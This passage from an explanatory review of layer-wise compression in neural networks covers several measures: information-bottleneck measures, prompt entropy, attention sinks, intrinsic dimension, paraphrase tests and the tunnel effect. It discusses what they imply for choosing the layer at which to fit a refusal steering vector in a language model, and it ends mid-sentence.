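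Their replacement for I(X;T) averages how much single features, and all features but one, reveal about the network's correct predictions. This average is zero for the two-bit example and half a bit for a network that just copies the first bit. The measure fell during training with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, and in image classifiers of up to 110 layers. In BERT, an early language model, the curves varied widely unless the researchers first trained it on random labels.

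A fall in this measure means predictions depend more on combinations of features. Westphal and colleagues compute it from inputs and predictions, still using bins, and get one curve for a whole training run. Their result therefore recovers a compression phase but does not show that any hidden layer discards information.

The OLMo2 study is more relevant because it found the two phases in the pretraining of a language model. Conklin and colleagues scale every hidden state to length one and compare its direction with a set of random directions. From this they estimate how widely the hidden states are spread, both across all tokens and within each token type or short sequence of tokens. They measure information about the input as the difference between these two estimates, which falls when the hidden states of different tokens overlap more in direction.

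By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 followed the same path as the 7-billion one, while the 1-billion version moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum. The smallest model's representation also encoded more about the identity of single tokens and less about their context. This is the best evidence so far that training makes something like wording less prominent in a language model's representations.

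Conklin and colleagues also compared compression with performance across 47 open models. Models that retained less information about individual tokens scored somewhat better on six benchmarks (a correlation of −0.38). The ratio of information about the following text to information about the input correlated with scores at 0.52, but did not predict how well models follow instructions. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these correlations do not show that compression caused the better scores.

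These studies all use the word "compression", but they measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | What a fall means |
|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby; Saxe and colleagues | Which bins the neurons' values fall into | Values crowd into fewer bins |
| Goldfeld and colleagues | How distinguishable hidden states are under added noise | Hidden states cluster |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | Exact information in a network that rounds | More inputs share a hidden state |
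| Westphal and colleagues | What single features, or all but one, reveal about correct predictions | Predictions depend more on combinations |
| Conklin and colleagues | How far a token or short sequence determines a hidden state's direction | Different tokens overlap more in direction |

Only the second and third rows describe networks that lose information in the strict sense, and those networks contain noise or coarse rounding.

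### Language models keep the whole prompt

A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a standard language model loses none of its prompt, and nothing above shows otherwise. They consider the distance between the final hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. The components of a transformer are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a negligibly thin set of them, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.

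Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights that separates the prompts, for example by making the last token attend to the first position where the prompts differ. Random starting weights then have probability zero of landing in the thin set of weights that do not separate them. Training preserves this result because a training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but does not flatten a whole region onto such a set.

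The proof does not cover ReLU, because ReLU has a corner at zero. The proof also requires the starting weights to come from a continuous distribution, since weights chosen by hand could break the result, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

The theorem is about the last token's hidden state after the final layer. The model computes that state from the hidden states of all the tokens at any earlier layer, so those, taken together, must also differ between prompts. At every layer, I(X;T) therefore equals H(X) and I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y), so all layers are at the same point on the information plane. The strict reading of claim 1 therefore fails for the middle layers.

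Tests on real models suggest that rounding matters little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-token states among 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The norms of hidden states usually grow with depth, which may explain the increase, but there is no sign of prompts merging in the middle layers. Prompts also remained distinct when Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits.

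### Information that is present but hard to use

Using this information to rebuild a prompt can take a lot of computation. The method starts at the first token and tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then moves on to the next token. This requires the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer. In GPT-2 Small, a 20-token prompt took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when candidates were tried in random order. The last token's final state alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues know of no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone.

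Probes and steering vectors use much simpler operations. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is s + 0.001w, where the meaning s and the wording w are each +1 or −1 and unrelated to each other. In exact arithmetic, anyone can recover both from the coordinate. If the coordinate also contains random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best possible guess about the wording is right only 54% of the time, while the meaning is still clear.

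The way a representation encodes information can also make it hard to use. For example, if two coordinates are each +1 or −1, their values determine whether they match, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

The developer therefore only needs wording to be hard for a linear method to pick up, and that depends on both the method and the layer.

Information that the task does not need can also remain easy to use all the way to the output. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture, and trained linear probes on the scores that the models gave to possible answer tokens. The scores for "Yes" and "No" alone revealed little beyond what affected the answer, such as noise in the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on these two scores identified the object's colour with 14% accuracy, compared with 12% by chance.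 When the probe used about as many scores as the model has layers (33 to 41 in the models tested), accuracy rose to 84%, almost as high as the 85% from hidden states. Some questions mentioned the colour, but probes also recovered properties that the question had left out, though less accurately.

Even the 20 highest scores, which several commercial services show to users, predicted many of these properties better than chance. Information therefore drops most sharply when the model picks a single token, after all the layers have finished. At least for methods that read the scores, the contrast between abstract middle layers and a superficial output is weaker than the compression argument suggests.

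### A corrected bound

The mathematical link between compression and generalization also needed correction. The bound that Tishby and Zaslavsky used assumes that the encoder, the map from inputs to hidden states, does not depend on the training data, but in practice the network learns the encoder from those data.

Suppose an encoder is a lookup table that outputs the stored label for each of 10,000 training prompts and "harmless" for everything else. It misses every harmful request outside its table. Yet its output has only two possible values, so K and |Y| are both 2, and the bound K|Y|/√n is 0.04, which seems to indicate excellent generalization. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points to an earlier construction of this kind by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues.

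Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected the bound in 2023 by adding a second term, I(φ;S), where φ is the encoder and S the training set. This term measures how much the encoder reveals about its training data. For the lookup table, the term is thousands of bits, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Yang and colleagues describe the corrected bound as the first rigorous generalization guarantee based on the information bottleneck.

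Their own contribution connects the new term to the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest total description of the data. If a computer stores the weights with finite precision, the encoder cannot reveal more about the training set than it takes to write the weights down:

I(φ;S) ≤ average length of a code for the weights, in bits

Finding a short code for millions of weights is impractical, so Yang and colleagues calculate a quantity called regret instead. Alice and Bob both have the training images, but only Alice has the labels, which she sends to Bob in blocks. After each block, both train the same network on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, so labels that the network predicts well take few bits. If all the labels take 400 bits to send this way, and would have taken 20 using the fully trained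 network's predictions, the regret is the difference, 380 bits. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the weights, provided that the network fits its training labels closely without largely memorizing them, a condition they cannot check directly.

Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. The relationship was similarly strong across 99 networks trained on the 100-class version. The estimated mutual information between inputs and hidden states, averaged over layers, had a linear correlation of only about 0.2 with the gap, but its rank correlation was 0.85 for the gap in loss and 0.74 for the gap in errors. Networks with more compressed hidden states therefore tended to generalize better in this setting, even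 though earlier experiments had shown that neither property guarantees the other.

The correlations are stronger evidence than the formal guarantee that comes with them. For deterministic training, the guarantee also includes a term for the information needed to specify which examples were used for training and which for testing. This term is so large that the guarantee, as stated, never rules out a network that gets every test example wrong.

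Even a much tighter bound would not help the developer choose a layer. The regret is a single number for the whole network and reflects how compactly one could describe its weights. One can evaluate the corrected bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues at each layer, but it limits the error of the network's final predictions, not that of a vector fitted at that layer. Both results also assume that test data come from the same source as training data, and Yang and colleagues tested no transformers. A refusal vector fitted on English prompts and used on Tajik ones falls outside all of these conditions.

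## Which layers of a language model are compressed, and which are abstract

Every layer retains the information in the prompt, so layers are compared for compression by their geometry. The two usual measures are prompt entropy and intrinsic dimension, and lower values of either indicate more compression. The two can give opposite results. In some models, the layers with low prompt entropy include those with the highest intrinsic dimension. Direct tests of abstraction also give different results about which layers are best.

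### Prompt entropy

Prompt entropy describes how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread out at a given layer. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' hidden states. The matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the tokens' total squared lengths along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and prompt entropy is the entropy of these shares:

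S(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Three perpendicular tokens of equal length each have a share of one third, so their entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three tokens. If two of them point in the same direction, the shares are two thirds and one third, and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits. If all three point in the same direction, the entropy is zero.

Prompt entropy compares tokens only within a single prompt, so a layer could have low prompt entropy and still give a question and its paraphrase very different hidden states.

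### The entropy valley

The main evidence for compressed, useful middle layers comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). They tested every layer of Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, which fills in masked words and reads the text in both directions; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. They turned each layer's hidden states into vectors for whole texts and scored these on 32 English tasks, including classification, clustering, reranking and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

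*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives scores for individual models. Using the best layer instead of the last raised the average score from 49.8% to 53.3% in Pythia-410M and from 64.7% to 66.8% in an 8-billion-parameter transformer. This comparison cannot show a loss, because the last layer is one of the candidates.

In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy also dropped sharply at mid-depth and rose again towards the output. This dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues explain it as an information bottleneck, in which predicting the next token leads the model to filter out detail in the middle layers, leaving a good balance of signal and noise. An image model that predicts the next patch had the same dip and was most accurate at mid-depth. Four image transformers with other training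 objectives improved up to the last layer.

But their other results suggest that the valley doesn't explain why middle layers do well. Prompt entropy stayed high throughout BERT and was much flatter in Mamba, yet the middle layers of both also beat the last layer. Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, so that objective does not always produce a deep valley.

Entropy and insensitivity to surface form are even more clearly distinct in fine-tuned models. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to represent whole texts. Both versions were less sensitive to typing errors than the original, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other.

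They also tested how sensitive each layer was to typing errors. They made corrupted copies of each prompt by splitting words and changing characters at random, then calculated two scores, LiDAR and DiME, that should be higher when copies of the same prompt stay close together. In Pythia-410M, both scores were negatively correlated with performance on the 32 tasks, and LiDAR was lowest in the middle layers. The scores also depend on how far apart different prompts are, so they don't isolate the effect of typing errors. Still, they provide no evidence that the middle layers did well because they were insensitive to spelling.

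A layer's average entropy can also hide large differences between prompts. In the 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues found that in the middle layers of transformers, prompts from a medical chatbot dataset split into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group. Prompt length, complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain the split.

### How one token can produce the valley

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that in many transformers, the first token's hidden-state vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others after an early layer. This token is often a special marker placed at the start of every text. Researchers call the vector's extreme values massive activations.

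Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the total squared length of all the others. Let a, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the total squared length along any one direction. Choosing the first token's direction gives

λ₁ ≥ M + aR

Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower limit on the largest share:

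p₁ ≥ (c + a) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

As the first token grows, c grows and this limit approaches 1. Prompt entropy then has to approach zero, whatever the other tokens represent.

If the same three perpendicular tokens have squared lengths of 998, 1 and 1, their shares become 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and the entropy falls from 1.58 bits to about 0.02. The two small tokens have lost nothing, since on their own they still have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens. Dividing the first token's length by about 32 restores the original arrangement.

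The researchers measured the length of the first token's vector and the prompt entropy in six models, using 7,500 school maths problems. Layer-to-layer changes in the two had a correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theorem's upper limit on entropy almost equalled the measured entropy, so the first token accounted for nearly all the compression. The vector's length jumped at the same layer regardless of the text.

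Each transformer layer has a feed-forward component, which processes tokens one at a time. To test the cause directly, the researchers removed what this component adds to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B. The token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In two other models, the massive activations built up in stages, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them.

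Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the huge hidden state in Qwen3-4B appeared at one early layer and that the residual stream carried it forward. This model has no special opening marker, so the first token was an ordinary one that varied with the text. Even so, after that layer the first token's hidden state was nearly identical across inputs and changed little in the middle layers. The direction that dominates prompt entropy therefore contains almost no information about the prompt.

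Any component that is the same for harmful and harmless prompts cancels out when the developer subtracts one average from the other to get the refusal vector. Developers also usually compute this vector from tokens near the end of the instruction rather than the first token. A deep entropy valley at a layer is therefore very weak evidence of how good a difference-in-means vector from that layer is.

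### Whether the valley helps

The ablation shows that massive activations cause low prompt entropy. It does not show whether low entropy makes the middle layers more useful, because the researchers did not repeat the embedding tasks on the altered model. Repeating them would not fully answer the question, since the ablation also changed the model's attention. In the middle layers, many attention heads normally put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token passes on almost nothing, so these heads move little information between tokens. In LLaMA3 8B, the ablation removed both the sinks and the compression.

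Shi and colleagues weakened the influence of the massive activation by masking some dimensions of the input to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this slightly improved scores on five benchmarks, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Weakening the sinks moderately worked better than removing them. So the model seems to need the massive activation to some extent, but it performed better with the activation below full strength. However, these benchmarks test the model's answers rather than how well its middle layers represent meaning.

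*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* offers a three-phase account of the network:

- In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention mixes information broadly between tokens.
- From about 20% to 85% relative depth, the first token is huge, prompt entropy is low and mixing largely stops.
- In the last 15%, the other tokens catch up in length, entropy recovers, and attention picks out specific tokens to refine the prediction.

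The phases match some differences between tasks. When the researchers repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger models, scores peaked between 25% and 75% depth, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. Next-token prediction kept improving through the last layer. On one set of science questions, a linear probe did best in the middle layers, but answers read out through the model's own output matrix did not improve much until about halfway and then kept getting better. So a probe can sometimes pick up information that is not yet in a form the model can use to answer.

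The researchers suggest that compression helps embedding tasks by concentrating useful features in a few directions. The fact that embedding performance peaks in the compressed phase is weak evidence for this, because that phase covers about two thirds of the network and almost any peak away from the two ends would fall inside it. In LLaMA3 8B, the first token's representation is very large in nearly every layer, so prompt entropy can hardly help a developer choose between layers.

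### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension counts only the coordinates needed locally, so a thin wire bent through a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though it extends in three directions. Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbours. For each point i, let μᵢ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the most likely dimension for N points is

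d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

In one dimension, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 2.7 times as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only about 5% farther, because neighbours can lie in many more directions.

At very small distances, noise can hide the true dimension. An extension called GRIDE therefore compares the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours, which lets researchers look at larger neighbourhoods. It assumes that the ratios follow the distribution

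f(μ) = d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / [B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B is the beta function, a standard normalizing constant, and it picks the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. At k = 1 this gives the simpler formula above.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied GRIDE to five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers. They gave the models 20-word passages from books, Wikipedia and other text, and recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most layers, far below the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. In four models it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or about 20% to 63% of the way through the layers. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23.

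These layers overlap with the ones where prompt entropy is low. The two results are compatible because they describe different sets of points. Prompt entropy covers all the tokens of one prompt, including the first, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token from each of thousands of different passages. A first token whose representation is huge and nearly constant lowers prompt entropy but is not part of their calculation.

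Their results suggest that linguistic processing expands the space of hidden states. The peak in intrinsic dimension was absent in untrained models, grew during training, and shrank greatly when they shuffled the words of the text. A compression account based on intrinsic dimension would instead predict the fewest dimensions in the layers that do most to extract meaning.

Cheng and colleagues then tested abstraction more directly by training small neural networks as probes at every layer. Two probe tasks involved surface form, namely predicting a sentence's length and whether it contained a particular word. Accuracy on both fell as intrinsic dimension rose. Other tasks involved detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, a word had been replaced with one that did not fit, or the order of two clauses had been reversed. Accuracy on these was generally at or near its maximum in the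 layers where intrinsic dimension peaked.

The same pattern appeared on two practical tasks, detecting toxic comments and judging whether film reviews were positive. Linear classifiers reached close to their best accuracy during the peak in intrinsic dimension, and accuracy stayed high in later layers even though intrinsic dimension fell. For a developer who wants to detect toxic text, many layers would therefore work about equally well on familiar data. The clearest difference after the peak was that information about specific words became easier to extract again, probably because the model was preparing its output.

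So meaning becomes easy to read where intrinsic dimension is high, and it remains readable after the dimension falls. Cheng and colleagues also found that better language models tended to reach the peak in intrinsic dimension earlier, with a correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting depth and prediction error. They suggest that an earlier peak leaves more layers for refining the prediction, but they did not test whether changing the intrinsic dimension affects prediction.

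### When the choice of points changes the answer

Other studies have found the same rise and fall. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks at mid-depth for the last token of 100-word Wikipedia passages. Some models, including OLMo, Pythia and Qwen, had another peak in the late layers. In the six smaller models of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions.

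*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse while models were solving school maths problems. It measured the intrinsic dimension of the set of hidden states at successive steps of the written solutions. This dimension fell in the middle layers. Over a similar range of depths, the hidden states became more abstract in two ways: representations of problems with the same underlying rule but entirely different vocabulary became more similar, and probes identified the rule more accurately.

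This study and Cheng and colleagues both place abstraction in the middle layers, but intrinsic dimension there is low in this study and high in theirs. The results may differ because the two studies measured different sets of points. Passages on thousands of topics differ in many ways, and a model that analyses them well may need many dimensions to represent the differences. Steps in maths solutions have much more in common, so representing their shared rules may take fewer dimensions. Whether or not this explanation is right, low intrinsic dimension is not a reliable sign of abstraction.

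Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results also depend on the method. Valeriani and colleagues had earlier found meaning concentrated in the layers where intrinsic dimension fell, but they averaged all the tokens of a text and measured meaning with nearest neighbours instead of trained probes.

As a separate check, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used hidden states for image captions to predict recorded activity in high-level visual areas of the human brain. Layers after the high-dimensional phase gave the best predictions. This fits the idea that the model works out a text's meaning during that phase and that later layers can still use it, but the result does not favour the layers where either measure is at its extreme.

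### Testing wording against meaning

A probe can show that meaning is present at a layer without showing that it outweighs wording there. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) compares the influence of meaning and wording. Each test has three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For example, the original describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the paraphrase describes a building that contains the motorcycle, and the distractor puts the motorcycle outside.

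A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time. Rizwan and colleagues used about 10,000 examples from two datasets to test ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, plus two models trained specifically to represent the meaning of texts.

When the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence were averaged, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. With only the last token, it stayed flat or rose slowly across the same layers. The ordinary and instruction-tuned models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but improved results in the second. The two specialized models were nearly perfect on the easier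 dataset, where the distractor named a different person or thing, but still struggled when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to name the token at each position. Accuracy was high in the early layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. This supports the part of claim 2 that says wording fades in the middle layers. The other part, that meaning becomes clearer, did not hold. On classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and related tasks, scores rose through the early layers, fell at mid-depth and rose again. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the final one.

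The low point came at about 40% to 60% depth, where prompt entropy was lowest and began to recover. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that at this depth "the model is maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful." One of the specialized models, which can attend to the whole text at once, had a similar dip although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy cannot be the whole cause of the dip.

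Shared words can cause the most errors at the depths where linear probes are worst at identifying individual words, because the two tests measure different things. If a layer transforms every token in a complicated way that depends on its neighbours, a linear probe may fail to identify the tokens even though two sentences with nearly the same words in the same order still get similar hidden states. For a vector to still work after a text is paraphrased, texts with the same meaning must be closer together than texts with the same words, in addition to the wording being hard to decode.

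The same weakness can affect interventions. Rizwan and colleagues used an existing method to change 2,000 facts stored in the weights of Llama-3-8B, then asked about unrelated facts, which the edits should not have affected. The edits changed the model's top prediction in 56.6% of prompts that shared the wording of an edit and in 49.3% of prompts with different wording. Shared wording therefore made the damage worse, but most of the damage occurred without it. The edits permanently changed the weights, so steering vectors may behave differently. Rizwan and colleagues recommend testing steering with similar control prompts, which share words with the target but ask for something else.

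### Why the embedding results differ

Skean and colleagues disagree with Rizwan and colleagues less than it appears. Both found that the last layer is often not the best. A layer at 85% depth counts as intermediate in a comparison with the last layer, so the gains of 2% to 16% are compatible with a peak late in the network. The two groups do disagree about whether the best layers also have the lowest prompt entropy.

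The choice of tasks explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. Ten of the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used were clustering or reranking, and scores on these types of task did not dip at mid-depth in the newer study by Rizwan and colleagues. Clustering scores generally improved with depth, while reranking scores barely changed. Rizwan and colleagues also included retrieval, which was not among the 32 tasks. But both studies covered classification and sentence similarity, sometimes with the same datasets, so the choice of tasks cannot explain all of the difference.

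The models differ too. Skean and colleagues did much of their layer-by-layer analysis on small models such as Pythia-410M, while Rizwan and colleagues used newer ones with up to 12 billion parameters. Size alone is unlikely to explain the different results, because *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found peaks between 25% and 75% depth in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The newer models' training may matter, but no study here has varied training while keeping other factors fixed.

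How researchers combine token vectors into one also affects the result. Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors for ordinary models and used the last token's vector for the specialized ones. If an average includes a first token whose vector is a thousand times longer than the others, that token can obscure the differences between sentences. This could contribute to a dip in exactly the layers with low prompt entropy. Averaging cannot be the only cause, because probes on single tokens also did worse in the middle layers, both at identifying a token and at identifying a word's sense in context.

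A test like the one with three sentences would be more useful to the developer than either geometric measure. The developer could take a harmful request, a paraphrase or translation of it, and a harmless request with similar wording, and check which two are closest at each layer. The check should use the same token position as the steering vector, since averages and last tokens gave different results. It would show whether a layer groups harmful requests by meaning, but not whether adding a vector there changes the model's behaviour.

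| Measure | What it captures | Depth it picks out | Does it support "most compressed means most abstract"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*) | Spread of one prompt's tokens, which a huge first token can dominate | Lowest at about 20–85% | It measures compression only |
| Embedding tasks (Skean and colleagues) | Usefulness of a layer's text vectors | Often best near the middle | Partly: the depths match in Pythia, but BERT and Mamba have good middle layers without a deep valley |
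| Embedding tasks on larger models (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*) | The same | Best at 25–75% | Weakly: the compressed phase covers most of the network |
| Intrinsic dimension of different passages (Cheng and colleagues) | Coordinates needed to describe last-token states locally | Highest at about 20–63%, later in OPT | No: meaning becomes readable where dimension is highest |
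| Intrinsic dimension during maths solutions (*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*) | Coordinates needed to describe successive steps locally | Lowest in the middle layers | Yes, for this kind of text |
| Token-identity probes (Rizwan and colleagues) | How easily a linear method can name each token | Lowest around the middle | Only in part: wording fades, but meaning does not become clearer |
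| Paraphrase and distractor test (Rizwan and colleagues) | Whether similarity follows meaning or shared words | Often weak around the middle, better in later layers | No |

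## Experiments on compression and distribution shift

Claim 3 is that a direction learned in a compressed layer still works when the surface of the input changes. Two types of experiment are relevant to this claim. Some researchers train a classifier on each layer of a finished network and check which classifiers still work on shifted data. Others train a network with a penalty that forces it to compress, then compare it with a network trained without the penalty. Most of this work uses image classifiers, so it provides only indirect evidence about language models.

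### Classifiers on every layer of an image model

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states in existing image networks, without changing the networks' weights. They tested the classifiers on nine datasets with several types of distribution shift. In Colored MNIST, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. The digit's colour predicts the label better than its shape does in the training images, but not in the test images. Other datasets add noise to pictures or change their style. For some datasets, the score is the network's performance on the subgroup it handles worst, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

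In the few-shot design, the classifiers train on examples of the shifted data, which shows how much usable information each layer contains. With plenty of shifted examples, the best intermediate layer compared with the last hidden layer as follows:

| Dataset | Gain in ResNets (percentage points) | Gain in vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C (noisy pictures, 10 classes) | +6.3 | +1.3 |
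| CIFAR-100C (noisy pictures, 100 classes) | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst subgroup) | +6.3 | – |

A ResNet combines information from neighbouring pixels, and the later layers of the ResNets tested here have fewer dimensions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, processes them much as a language model processes tokens, and keeps the same number of dimensions throughout. Vision transformers are more similar to language models than ResNets are, and their gains are near zero.

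The zero-shot design is closer to the developer's situation, because the classifiers train only on the original data. In this setting, using intermediate layers in ResNets raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 56% to 82% in CelebA, from 21% to 46% in MultiCelebA, and from 79% to 87% in Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly suggests the type of bird. The average gain was 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10C, depending on the model, and 0.3 to 2 points on four sets of unusual or restyled ImageNet photographs. On unshifted data, accuracy generally rose with depth, so a developer who tested only on such data would tend to choose too late a layer.

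However, Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled examples of the shifted data, even in the zero-shot design. For the ImageNet variants, they chose it on the test data itself. The developer would need labelled Tajik prompts to do the same, and could then also use them to fit the vector. A layer chosen for one dataset may also be wrong for another, since the best layer for CIFAR-10C was often not the best for CIFAR-100C, even with the same type of noise. The developer could instead use the layer just before the last hidden layer, which requires no shifted data to choose. In the ResNets, this layer beat the last hidden layer on every dataset where Uselis and Oh compared depths, and in Waterbirds it gave 86.7%, nearly all of the gain.

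Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers do better because the shift moves their hidden states less. To score each layer, they divided the average squared distance between training and test examples of the same subgroup by the average squared distance among the training examples, then took the ratio's difference from 1. A score of zero means that the test examples are no farther from the training examples than those are from one another. For rare subgroups, the score was much higher at the last hidden layer than at intermediate ones. Layers with higher scores also tended to have lower accuracy on noisy pictures.

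The last hidden layer was also the most compressed. Its hidden states clustered most tightly around their class averages, relative to the distance between classes, even on noisy images. The number of dimensions does not explain its poor performance. When Uselis and Oh reduced every layer of a ResNet to 512 dimensions, layer 6 still reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10C, while the last hidden layer reached only 69.9%.

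### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues had already linked late compression to poor transfer in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023). They found that the early layers of deep image classifiers, called the extractor, separate the classes well enough for a linear classifier. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the extractor's representations and add little accuracy. In a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, linear classifiers on layer 7 already reached 95% of the final accuracy.

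They measured compression by numerical rank, the number of directions in which the hidden states vary by more than a thousandth of the maximum. In the tunnel, the rank fell to about the number of classes. Each class shrank towards its centre while the centres moved apart, which is the kind of geometric compression Goldfeld and colleagues described.

To test transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not been trained on. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. Making a simple network deeper only lengthened its tunnel. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel and delayed the drop in accuracy.

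This test changes the classes and trains the classifier on the new ones, whereas the developer wants to detect the same harmful meaning in different wording. A layer that has kept only what separates cats from trucks will struggle to separate two kinds of flower, much as the compressed layer in the earlier example failed to represent the risk of self-harm. The zero-shot experiments by Uselis and Oh are closer to the developer's problem because they keep the classes fixed, and the most compressed layer did worse there too.

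Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel effect is, using 64 networks and 8,604 linear classifiers. In 39 networks, the last hidden layer's accuracy on new datasets was less than 80% of the best layer's, which they count as a strong tunnel. By the same measure, 13 networks had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none.

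Training data made the most difference to the share of accuracy retained. Adding classes had the greatest effect, even when the total number of images stayed the same. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share from 64% to 78%. Higher resolution also helped, but extra depth made tunnels stronger. Every network trained on the small CIFAR images had a tunnel, but most of the eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet collection had none. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis. They proposed that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network.

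This may explain why Uselis and Oh found their largest gains in networks trained on narrow datasets and their smallest on the ImageNet variants. Language models train on far more varied data, with tens of thousands of possible next tokens rather than ten or a hundred classes. The revised hypothesis would therefore predict a weak tunnel or none in language models, although Harun and colleagues tested only image models.

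The main problem for the compression argument is that when intermediate layers of these image models outperformed the last layer, they were less compressed than it. They may have done better because they had not yet discarded features that the training labels made redundant. For example, in a portrait collection where hair colour and gender are correlated, a network can fit most labels without keeping the two fully separate.

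The language-model results from Cheng and colleagues are compatible with this picture because the intrinsic dimension of different passages was highest around the middle layers and lower afterwards. Prompt entropy gives the opposite ranking, but it does not compare different inputs, as rank and class clustering do. A developer who cites the image experiments to support using middle layers is therefore citing evidence that less compression helps.

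### The generalization ridge in language models

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, looked for a similar pattern in four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. For most tests, they fine-tuned the models on the task. They estimated how much information each layer's hidden state contains about the next token, I(T;Y), and found that the estimate usually rose with depth, peaked before the final layer and then fell. They call the peak the generalization ridge, and argue that the layers around it contain the most general features while the final layers memorize the training data.

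Their estimator works on similarities between examples. They scale the last token's hidden state to length one for each of N prompts and build a matrix G with entries

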